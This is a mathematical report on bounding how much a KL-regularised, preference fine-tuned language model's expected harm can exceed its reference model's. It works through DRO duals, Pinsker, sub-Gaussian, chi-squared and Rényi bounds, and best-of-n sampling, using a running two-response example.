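# How Far Can a Fine-Tuned Model's Risk Move from Its Reference Model's? Distributionally Robust Bounds and KL Regularisation

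## Risk, reference models and preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that its answers agree better with human judgments of quality or safety. Most methods also penalise the model for moving far from where it started. The penalty has practical motives, but it also raises the mathematical question of how much more harm the new model can do if it stays close to the old one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and generalisation theory both bear on this question. DRO, which grew out of statistics, operations research and control theory, deals with the worst outcome over all probability distributions near a given one. Generalisation theory deals with what can be inferred from a finite sample about average behaviour on new cases. Applying either theory requires exact definitions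 of "harm" and "close".

### Risk and the risk gap

A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is the full text the model returns. The theory treats a language model as a policy π, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. The reference model, π_ref, is the fixed policy that fine-tuning starts from. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, a pretrained model that developers have trained further on examples of good answers.

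A cost function c(x,y) attaches to each response a number between 0 and 1. The risk of a policy is its expected cost when prompts come from a stated distribution ρ:

R(π) = E[c(x,y)], with x drawn from ρ and y from π(·|x).

The risk gap is R(π) − R(π_ref), with the same cost function and prompts in both terms. A positive gap means that fine-tuning increased the risk. Reward is negative cost, r = −c. If a paper instead puts rewards between 0 and 1, the two definitions differ by a constant, which cancels in the gap.

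The example used throughout has one prompt and two possible responses, a harmful one with cost 1 and a harmless one with cost 0. The reference model gives the harmful response with probability 1%, so its risk is 0.01. If a fine-tuned policy gives it with probability 3%, the risk gap is 0.02.

### From comparisons to a fine-tuned policy

In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first sample two responses to the same prompt from the supervised model, and human labellers say which they prefer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Such comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater may be unable to decide whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 yet easily pick the better of two answers.

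The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that only the difference matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred about 73% of the time. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model r̂, by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)) over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Its output is called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which is the quantity people care about.

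Preference comparisons determine a reward only up to a function of the prompt alone. Adding such a function changes no preference probability, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy under the penalised objective either. The shift cancels in the risk gap, since both policies face the same prompts, but it means that a reward model's raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

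Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over prompts and the fine-tuned policy's own responses to them. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

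This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later theory rests on it. Fix a prompt and treat the probabilities π(y|x) as free variables that must sum to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β·(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Everything except the reward and the log ratio is constant in y, so the log ratio equals r(x,y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

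π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference model reweighted towards high reward. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, adds that this solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave, and that the same formula covers training on verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check of correctness. The derivation needs π_ref to give positive probability to every response that π may use. As β grows the solution returns to the reference model, and as β shrinks to zero it piles up on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model can produce at all.

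In the running example, with the correct reward (−1 for the harmful response, 0 for the harmless one) and β = 0.5, the harmful probability falls from 1% to about 0.14%. But the formula favours higher-scoring responses even when the scores are wrong. If the reward model instead scores the harmful response one point above the harmless one, then with β = 0.9 the harmful probability rises from 1% to about 3%, which is the fine-tuned policy described above.

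It also describes an ideal. Practical algorithms sample responses and take gradient steps on objectives that only approximate this one, and they don't enumerate every possible text to compute Z(x).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between two responses. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model leaves a loss on the policy itself:

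−E[ log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ].

Developers can minimise this loss on stored comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The KL penalty no longer appears as a term, but its coefficient β and reference model π_ref remain in the loss. The loss depends on the change in the odds relative to the reference model. In the example, the bracketed difference therefore starts at zero, even though the reference model already favours the harmless response by 99 to 1. If training halves the harmful probability to 0.5%, the odds become 199 to 1, and the difference in log ratios, before multiplying by β, is log(199/99), or about 0.70.

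### Measuring the distance from the reference model

All the distances used here are defined using the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). For the policy that gives the harmful response 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference model, the ratio is 3 on that response and 0.97/0.99, about 0.98, on the harmless one.

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio under π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the example gives

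0.03·log 3 + 0.97·log(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Averaging the reversed log ratio under the reference model gives about 0.0092 instead, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of that field, treats the two orders as defining different sets of nearby distributions. Fine-tuning uses KL(π‖π_ref), which is infinite if π puts any probability on a response to which π_ref gives none. Language models seldom assign a text a probability of exactly zero, but they often assign extremely small ones.

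Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. Here that is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it also equals the largest difference between the two policies' expectations of any function with values between 0 and 1, which is a more useful form for risk. In the example, the cost function attains this maximum, so the risk gap equals the total variation.

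The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the density ratio under the reference model:

0.01·(3 − 1)² + 0.99·(0.97/0.99 − 1)² ≈ 0.0404.

Because it squares the ratio, it reacts strongly when a policy makes a rare response much more common.

| Probability of the harmful response | Risk gap | Density ratio on that response | Total variation | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
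| 3% | 0.02 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.0132 | 0.0404 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.1445 | 0.818 |

A divergence alone doesn't show whether a policy is more or less harmful than the reference model, because it is positive both for a policy that halves the harm and for one that triples it.

Papers define χ² and penalty strength differently, which changes the constants. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of one half in front of χ², so the 0.0404 above becomes 0.0202 in its units. This report uses the definition without the half, as Kuhn and colleagues do, so the average density ratio under π is exactly 1 + χ². *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) writes the penalty as (1/η)·KL, so β = 1/η and a large η means a weak penalty.

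### Quantities easily mistaken for the risk gap

The generalisation gap compares a sample with a population. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines it for RLHF as the absolute difference between an average over n prompts, with K sampled responses to each, and the value of the objective over the whole population. The sample average uses the learned reward and a KL estimate with extreme log ratios clipped, while the population value uses the true reward and the exact KL. The gap therefore includes reward error and clipping error as well as sampling noise. In the example, a developer who draws 100 responses from the policy with a true risk of 3% has about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful response, which would be a generalisation gap of 0.03. Because the gap is measured for only one policy, it would not show whether the reference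 model was any better.

The suboptimality gap compares the trained policy with a better one. Huang and colleagues write J(π) for the expected true reward and bound J(π_comp) − J(π), where π_comp is any comparator policy, often the best available. A policy that gives the harmful response 0.5% of the time has a suboptimality gap of 0.005 against a policy that never does, but its risk gap is −0.005, an improvement on the reference model. The two gaps are equal when the comparator is the reference model itself, because J(π_ref) − J(π) equals R(π) − R(π_ref). A theorem that bounds the suboptimality gap for every comparator at once, as the main one of Huang and colleagues does, therefore also bounds the risk gap.

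The most tempting substitute is the gain in proxy reward, because that is what developers watch during training. Write e = r̂ − r for the error of the reward model. Then

risk gap = −(gain in proxy reward) + (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]),

where the subscripts say which policy supplies the responses. A rising proxy reward lowers risk only if the reward model's average error does not rise by as much. With the reversed reward model from earlier, moving from 1% to 3% harmful responses raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and the risk by 0.02 as well. The error term accounts for the difference: it grows by 0.04. When true reward falls while the proxy keeps climbing, the usual name is overoptimisation. Note also that a constant error is harmless. What does the damage is error that is larger on the responses the new policy has learned to favour.

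### What is uncertain, and for whom

Kuhn and colleagues define DRO as choosing the decision that minimises the worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set, a family of distributions consistent with the available information. Many such sets contain every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution, which typically comes from historical data. The worst case then represents ignorance about the world. Applying DRO to fine-tuning requires choosing what to treat as unknown, and there are several candidates.

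The distribution that varies can be the distribution of responses. With the cost function and the prompts fixed, the problem is to find the largest risk of any policy π within a KL budget of the reference model. In the example, this is the highest probability that the harmful response can reach. Even though a developer can sample from the fine-tuned model, the worst case is still useful before training, or for harms that nobody has thought to test for, because it depends only on how close the model stays to the reference.

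The reward can also be uncertain. The policy may be known exactly, while the true reward lies somewhere in a set around the proxy, and the adversary picks costs instead of probabilities. For instance, the response that the example labels harmless might be medical advice with an error that raters missed, and its real cost might be 0.2. Constraining the policy can't rule out such a mistake, but the mistake will have little effect on the gap if the policy stays very close to the reference model.

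Tang and colleagues distinguish the prompt distribution used for labelling from the one used for evaluation, because a change in either the prompts or the policy can take the model outside the data its reward is based on. Preferences can also shift, when the raters who made the comparisons want different things from the people who later use the model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) is one of the papers that apply DRO to alignment under such shifts. Zhao writes the risk under a new distribution as the old risk plus a term for the change. This term concerns a single model under two distributions, so it differs from the risk gap, which compares two models on the same distribution.

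Suppose the example had a second prompt, on which the reference model gives a harmful response 20% of the time and the fine-tuned model 40%. If this prompt makes up 1% of the training mixture, the risk gap on that mixture is 0.0218 and the average KL is 0.014 nats. If it makes up half of the prompts users send, the gap is 0.11 and the average KL is 0.059 nats, even though neither model has changed. So the average KL measured on training prompts does not limit the gap on a different mixture.

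## The largest risk possible within a KL budget

A KL budget fixes how far a policy may move from the reference model, but not in which direction. Write ρ for the budget in nats (the letter stood for the prompt distribution in the definition of risk). The highest risk that the budget permits is the solution of a DRO problem:

maximise E_π[c] over all policies π with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ρ.

The largest risk within a KL budget can be found by minimising over a single positive number, even though a policy has a separate probability for every possible text.

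### Reducing the problem to one variable

Take one prompt at a time. The reduction starts from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey:

KL(π‖π_ref) = sup over f of { E_π[f] − log E_ref[exp(f)] }.

Here f ranges over all bounded functions of the response, and "sup" means the least upper bound. Kuhn and colleagues derive it from a general theory of divergences, but a direct argument is shorter. For any f, define the tilted policy

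π_f(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(f(y)) / E_ref[exp(f)].

The log ratio of π to π_ref then splits into the log ratio of π to π_f, plus f, minus log E_ref[exp(f)]. Averaging over responses from π gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_f) + E_π[f] − log E_ref[exp(f)].

KL divergence is never negative, so

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)],

with equality exactly when π = π_f.

To bring in the cost, set f = c/λ for some λ > 0 and multiply through by λ. Any policy within the budget has KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ρ, and therefore

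E_π[c] ≤ λρ + λ·log E_ref[exp(c/λ)].

The policy π has disappeared from the right-hand side. Each λ gives a valid bound, and the best of them is

min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ·log E_ref[exp(c/λ)] }.

This minimum is the dual of the original problem. The argument so far shows only that the worst risk cannot exceed it, but the two are equal. The derivation used two inequalities, one from dropping KL(π‖π_f) and one from replacing the policy's KL with ρ. Both hold with equality if π is the tilted policy for c/λ and its KL is exactly ρ. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the KL of the tilted policy rises continuously from zero to log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the costliest responses. Every budget ρ below log(1/p) therefore has a λ for which the tilted policy's KL equals ρ. With a budget of log(1/p) or more, a policy can produce only the costliest responses, and the bound approaches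 their cost as λ shrinks to zero.

Kuhn and colleagues establish this equality for a wide class of divergences, whenever the budget is positive and mild regularity conditions hold. Their dual has a second multiplier, for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) minimises over that multiplier for KL, which leaves the logarithm above. The paper assumes that E_ref[exp(tc)] is finite for every t. This is always true for costs between 0 and 1 but may fail for an unbounded score, and with heavy enough tails the right-hand side is infinite for every λ.

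The best λ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk grows with the budget, in units of risk per nat.

In financial risk theory, the same quantity is called entropic value-at-risk. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) writes the budget as −ln α, so a budget of 0.1 nats corresponds to α ≈ 0.905 and a budget of 4.6 nats to α ≈ 0.01. The paper also notes that the worst-case distribution puts no probability on outcomes that the reference distribution excludes, so the measure doesn't depend on how bad those outcomes are. For a language model, this means that the bound covers only harms the reference model could already produce, however rarely.

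### The worst case has the form of an RLHF policy

The proof also identifies the worst policy:

π_worst(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(c(x,y)/λ).

This is the formula for the RLHF optimum, with the cost in place of the reward and λ in place of β. If a reward model's score is a positive multiple of the cost, plus any term that depends only on the prompt, then exactly optimising the usual KL-penalised objective produces the highest-risk policy possible at the KL it reaches. Ordinary training with such a reward would therefore reach the bound.

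In the running example, with a budget of 0.1 nats, the dual asks for the smallest value of

0.1·λ + λ·log(0.99 + 0.01·exp(1/λ)).

The bound on the risk is 0.117 at λ = 1 and 0.132 at λ = 0.25, and both values are valid. Its minimum, at λ ≈ 0.463, is about 0.0805. The harmful response can therefore reach a probability of about 8.05%, under a policy whose KL is exactly 0.1 nats. With the reversed reward model, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.463 turns the earlier 3% policy into this one. The minimising λ is also the rate at which the largest possible risk grows with the KL budget, so another 0.01 nats would add about 0.46 percentage points.

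A policy that always gives the harmful response has a density ratio of 100 on that response, so its KL divergence from the reference model is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. If the budget is at least that large, the KL constraint offers no protection against this harm.

Because the example has only two responses, a policy can move away from the reference model only by changing the probability of harm, so any policy that raises this probability has the largest risk possible for its KL. Real fine-tuning also changes tone, length and layout. Suppose the harmless response came in two equally harmless versions, one as prose and one as a bulleted list, and the reference model chose between them evenly. A policy that chose the list nine times in ten, with the harmful probability still at 1%, would be about 0.36 nats from the reference model. The bound at 0.36 nats allows about 18% harm, although the actual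 risk is still 1%. A measured KL therefore gives an upper bound on the risk gap, and the true gap may be much smaller.

With several prompts, the budget limits the average KL, and the dual contains the average over prompts of log E_ref[exp(c/λ)], with the same λ for every prompt. In the earlier pair of prompts, the reference model's harm rates are 1% and 20%. If each prompt makes up half the traffic, an average budget of 0.1 nats allows the risk to rise from 10.5% to about 25%. The worst policy has a KL of about 0.018 nats on the first prompt, where harm rises to 3.4%, and about 0.182 nats on the second, where it rises to 47%. Enforcing 0.1 nats on each prompt separately would lower the worst-case risk only slightly, to about 24%.

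### Closed forms from the tails of the reference model

The dual needs the whole distribution of costs under the reference model. Simpler bounds follow from partial knowledge of that distribution. Substitute t = 1/λ and subtract the reference risk from both sides:

risk gap ≤ min over t > 0 of [ρ + ψ(t)]/t, where ψ(t) = log E_ref[exp(t·(c − E_ref[c]))].

The function ψ measures how far the reference model's costs spread above their mean. A large t gives more weight to the rarest and highest-cost responses. Any upper bound on ψ gives an upper bound on the risk gap, and ψ does not depend on the fine-tuned model.

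For costs between 0 and 1, the second derivative of ψ at t is the variance of the cost under the policy tilted by t·c. No quantity confined to that interval has a variance above 1/4. Since ψ and its first derivative vanish at zero, ψ(t) ≤ t²/8. The expression to minimise becomes ρ/t + t/8, which is smallest at t = √(8ρ), and the result is Pinsker's inequality:

risk gap ≤ √(ρ/2).

At 0.1 nats this gives 0.224, so Pinsker permits about 23.4% harm in the example, nearly three times the exact answer.

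The constant in the bound depends on how the reward's range is measured. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the bound as R_max·√(KL/2) for rewards between 0 and R_max, which agrees with the formula above. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the largest absolute value of the reward, M, and obtains M·√(2·KL). This form suits rewards between −M and M, but it is twice as loose for costs between 0 and 1 and would permit about 46% harm in the example.

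Reward models usually produce unbounded scores, as Mroueh points out, so boundedness is often the wrong assumption. The usual replacement is a sub-Gaussian condition:

ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2 for all t.

A Gaussian variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, so the condition says that the tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. Minimising ρ/t + σ²t/2 gives t = √(2ρ)/σ and

risk gap ≤ √(2σ²ρ).

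Mroueh proves this bound for any policy with finite KL from the reference model, so no training algorithm can exceed it. It limits falls in expected reward as well as gains. A later version under the same title (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2025) still requires the reward to have sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, but sets no condition on its tails under the fine-tuned policy. If those are also known to be sub-Gaussian, a second bound applies, which uses the fine-tuned policy's σ² and the KL in the opposite order. Mroueh takes the smaller of the two bounds.

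The σ² in the condition is easy to confuse with the variance, but it is never smaller and, for rare harms, is much larger. In the running example, the variance of the cost is 0.0099, but the smallest σ² that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.107, which gives a bound of 15.6% harm at 0.1 nats. A developer who used the variance instead would get 5.4%, which is not a valid bound because a policy can reach 8.05%.

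A weaker condition allows heavier tails. Costs are sub-gamma on the right, with variance factor σ² and scale b, if

ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/(2(1 − bt)) for 0 < t < 1/b.

For small t this resembles the Gaussian condition, but the right-hand side goes to infinity as t approaches 1/b. Choosing t = √(2ρ)/(σ + b√(2ρ)) gives

risk gap ≤ √(2σ²ρ) + bρ.

The extra term is linear in the budget, so it dominates when the budget is large. For example, an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1 has σ² = 1 and b = 1. A budget of one nat can raise its mean by up to about 2.15, against a bound of 2.41. The mean of a Gaussian cost with the same variance could rise by only 1.41. At five nats, the increases are about 7.1 for the exponential cost and 3.2 for the Gaussian.

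For rare harms, the sub-gamma bound is the tighter one, even though it also applies to costs too heavy-tailed to satisfy a stronger condition. A classical calculation due to Bernstein shows that a cost that never exceeds its mean by more than 1 is sub-gamma on the right, with its ordinary variance as σ² and b = 1/3. In the running example this gives √(0.0198·ρ) + ρ/3, which at 0.1 nats permits 8.8% harm, close to the exact figure.

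| KL budget (nats) | Exact worst-case harm | Sub-gamma bound | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.48% | 1.48% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.70% | 2.74% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.05% | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 27.6% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 48.4% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 87.6% | no limit below 100% |

Pinsker's bound is loose here because it assumes a variance of 1/4, the variance of a harm that occurs half the time. If the reference model were harmful 50% of the time, the exact worst case at 0.1 nats would be 72.0%, and Pinsker would give 72.4%. The dual and the sub-gamma form are better choices when the reference model rarely does harm and the rate can be estimated.

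All these conditions concern the reference model, which a developer can sample before fine-tuning. But they are conditions on its tails, and the responses that determine whether they hold may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### Policies that reach the bounds

A bound of the form √(2σ²·KL) would matter less if no policy came near it. A Gaussian reward shows that one can. Suppose that under the reference model the reward r has mean μ and variance σ². The RLHF formula multiplies its density by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Completing the square shows that the result is again Gaussian, with the same variance and mean μ + σ²/β. The KL between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²). Therefore

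gain = σ²/β = √(2σ²·KL),

exactly, for every β. The example transfers to harm at once: if the cost is Gaussian under the reference model, a reward that tracks it produces a risk gap equal to the bound.

Best-of-n sampling comes close without training anything. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. The procedure defines a policy, and many papers have reported its KL from the reference model as

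log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula is easiest to derive for a reward with a continuous distribution and no ties. Let u be the rank of a response among all the reference model's responses, as a number between 0 and 1. Under the reference model u is uniform. The largest of n independent ranks has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio. The KL is the average of its logarithm:

∫ n·u^(n−1)·[log n + (n−1)·log u] du = log n − (n−1)/n,

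because the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1 is −1/n.

Because language models produce discrete text, the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true KL is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every prompt, assuming a finite number of possible responses, each with a distinct reward. The paper's counterexample to equality has two equally likely outcomes. The policy can at most return the better outcome every time, so its KL stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

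Mroueh proves the same inequality differently, without requiring distinct rewards. The proof assumes only that the same randomised rule can recover the distribution of responses from the reward alone for both the reference model and the best-of-n policy. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. Mroueh then uses the fact that processing two distributions in the same way, for instance by merging many ranks into one response, cannot increase the KL between them. Equality holds when rewards are distinct and their cumulative distribution function under the reference model is continuous and strictly increasing.

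The formula can be very accurate for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 100 and δ = one in a million, this bound is about 0.02 nats. The condition fails if the reference model is likely to give a particular short response, such as a refusal or a one-word answer that it gives most of the time.

For n = 100 the formula gives log 100 − 0.99 ≈ 3.62 nats, so the sub-Gaussian bound on the gain in reward is √(2·3.62)·σ ≈ 2.69σ. If the reward is Gaussian, best-of-100 gains σ times the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws, or about 2.51σ, which is about 93% of the bound. An exact tilt would need only about 3.14 nats for the same gain.

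The procedure amplifies harm equally well. In the running example, with the reversed reward model, best-of-100 returns the harmful response whenever at least one of the 100 draws is harmful, which happens 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% of the time. The formula gives a KL of 3.62 nats, but the true value is about 2.27 because the harmless response is far too common for the formula to be accurate. A developer who relied on the formula would overestimate the distance from the reference model and get a bound of 87% harm, which is cautious but less informative than the bound from the true KL.

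### The same limit on benefit

The derivation does not require c to be a harm. If c is the true reward instead, the dual gives the largest improvement possible within the budget. A developer who tightens the KL constraint to limit harm therefore also limits how much good fine-tuning can do. If the reward is Gaussian under the reference model, the two limits are equal.

When harm is rare, eliminating it takes much less KL divergence than making it certain. In the running example, removing the harmful response altogether takes −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The same divergence in the wrong direction raises harm from 1% to 2.7%. A budget too small to permit serious deterioration can therefore be large enough to eliminate the harm, provided that the reward identifies it correctly. Raising a rare benefit, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem, from 1% to certainty takes 4.6 nats, the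 same as for the harm.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound on the gain with an identity. For the exact RLHF optimum, the log ratio to the reference model is r/β minus a constant. Averaging it under the optimum gives KL(π‖π_ref), and averaging its negative under the reference model gives KL(π_ref‖π). The constants cancel in the sum, which leaves

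gain in reward = β·[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

For the 8.05% policy, with the reversed reward, the two divergences are 0.100 and 0.052 nats and β is 0.463. Multiplying the sum of the divergences by β gives 0.0705, which is the increase in the harmful probability.

The earlier √KL bound is achieved in the Gaussian case, where both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the identity gives a gain of σ²/β, which equals the bound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call the bound "non-achievable" and present their identity as disproving √KL scaling. The identity does show that the gain need not follow a square root for other reward distributions. In the running example, the bound has to flatten out because the harmful probability cannot rise above 1.

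They also rewrite the gain as a covariance, under the reference model, between the reward and the density ratio. A developer can then estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and KL from reference samples alone. They estimated this curve for a safety task and a summarisation task and compared it with the results of actual methods. Best-of-n came close to the curve, but PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, gained substantially less reward for the same KL. If these algorithms were equally inefficient when the reward favoured harm, the worst-case bound would overstate the damage they do. However, that inefficiency would be specific to current optimisers, and best-of-n already shows that a simple procedure can avoid it.

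## Other measures of distance from the reference model

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, but the same ratio can be summarised in other ways, and each gives its own bound on the risk gap. Fix a prompt and write w for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the reference model gives positive probability to every response that π uses, then E_π[c] = E_ref[w·c]. Since w averages to 1 under the reference model,

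risk gap = E_ref[(w − 1)·c].

Most of the bounds follow from this identity, by limiting w in one way and the cost c in another.

### Total variation

For costs between 0 and 1, the risk gap can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between π and π_ref. Responses that are more likely under π than under π_ref gain a total probability of TV, which adds at most TV to the risk, and the responses that lose probability can't add to it. For costs between a and b, the bound is (b − a)·TV. The gap equals this bound when every response that gains probability has cost b and every response that loses probability has cost a.

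This argument does not need the density ratio to be finite, so the bound also covers harms that the reference model never produces. But the allowed increase is the same however rare the harm was to begin with. A TV of 0.05 allows harm to rise from 1% to 6% or from 50% to 55%. TV also approaches its maximum of 1 quickly under strong selection. Mroueh shows that the TV of best-of-n is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), which is 0.25 for n = 2, 0.70 for n = 10 and 0.945 for n = 100.

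### Chi-squared divergence

Because w − 1 averages to zero under the reference model, subtracting the mean cost from c changes nothing:

risk gap = E_ref[(w − 1)·(c − E_ref[c])].

This is the covariance of w and c under the reference model. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a covariance to the product of the two standard deviations, and χ² is the variance of w, so

risk gap ≤ √(Var_ref(c)·χ²).

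The ratio of the two sides is the correlation between the density ratio w and the cost. The bound is therefore exact when w is a linear function of the cost, and far too high when fine-tuning has mostly changed things unrelated to harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version for the exact RLHF optimum in which the reward that judges the policy may differ from the reward that trained it. Training on a proxy then raises the average true reward only if, among the reference model's responses, those that the proxy makes more likely tend to have higher true reward.

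The χ² bound requires only that the cost have finite variance under the reference model. For example, if a cost exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. The KL dual gives no finite bound for such a heavy tail, but a χ² divergence of 0.5 limits the increase in mean cost to √(0.75·0.5), or about 0.61.

For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the reference probability, so rare harms get a tighter bound. In the running example the variance is 0.0099. The policy with 8.05% harm has a χ² of about 0.502, so the bound is √(0.0099·0.502) = 0.0705. This equals the true gap because, with only two responses, w is always a linear function of the cost.

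### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α positive and different from 1, is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E_ref[w^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order α grows. Its limit at α = 1 is the KL divergence, at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A bound on χ² therefore also bounds KL, but the reverse is not true. For the 8.05% policy, the values at α = 1, 2 and infinity are 0.100, 0.407 and 2.09.

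For α > 1 and costs between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz, gives

R(π) ≤ (R(π_ref)·exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

For the 8.05% policy, the bound is 12.3% at α = 2 and 8.1% at α = 4. The bound is exact for a policy that produces only harmful outputs. As α approaches 1, the exponent goes to zero and the bound tends to 1.

Mroueh uses orders between 0 and 1 to exploit knowledge of both policies' tails. Suppose that the cost is sub-Gaussian under each policy, with parameters σ_π² and σ_ref². Hölder's inequality gives, for any t > 0,

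E_ref[w^α] ≤ (E_π[exp(−(1 − α)tc)])^α · (E_ref[exp(αtc)])^(1−α),

because the exponential factors cancel when the two integrands are multiplied. Taking logarithms, applying the two sub-Gaussian conditions and dividing by α(1 − α) leaves

t·(risk gap) ≤ D_α/α + t²·[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²]/2.

The best choice of t gives Mroueh's result:

risk gap ≤ √(2·[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²]·D_α/α).

Setting α = 1 gives the previous section's KL bound based on the reference model's tails, and α = 0 gives the one based on the fine-tuned policy's tails. Suppose the cost is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 after fine-tuning. The true gap in mean cost is 1, and the bound is 1.28 at α = 1, 1.25 at α = 1/2 and 1.18 at α = 0. A developer can't use the two tighter bounds before training, because they depend on how the trained model's costs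 are spread.

Mroueh also suggests that constraining D_α with α below 1, instead of KL, may lower the maximum reward, and cites experiments in which policies trained with related penalties gained less reward. But D_α is never larger than KL for these orders, so at equal budgets every policy that satisfies the KL constraint also satisfies the Rényi one, and the best attainable reward is at least as high. The smaller gains therefore more likely came from the strength of the penalties or from the optimiser.

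### A cap on the density ratio

If w never exceeds M and the cost is never negative, then E_ref[w·c] ≤ M·E_ref[c], so

R(π) ≤ M·R(π_ref).

The bound doesn't require an upper limit on the cost. It also applies to any event, including one that nobody has thought to measure: if the event has probability p under the reference model, it has probability at most Mp under the new policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, note that capping w at M also limits KL and other divergences. KL is the average of log w under π, and 1 + χ² is the average of w under π, so KL is at most log M and χ² is at most M − 1.

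The M-fold bound is exact when the policy can multiply the probability of every costly response by M. This is impossible if costly responses are common, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) then gives the exact worst case. CVaR is a measure of tail losses from finance, the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes. For any threshold η,

E_π[c] ≤ η + E_π[(c − η)⁺] ≤ η + M·E_ref[(c − η)⁺],

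where (c − η)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The smallest value of the right-hand side over η is the standard formula for CVaR with q = 1/M. To reach it, set w = M on the costliest fraction 1/M of the reference model's responses and w = 0 on the rest, splitting any tie at the threshold.

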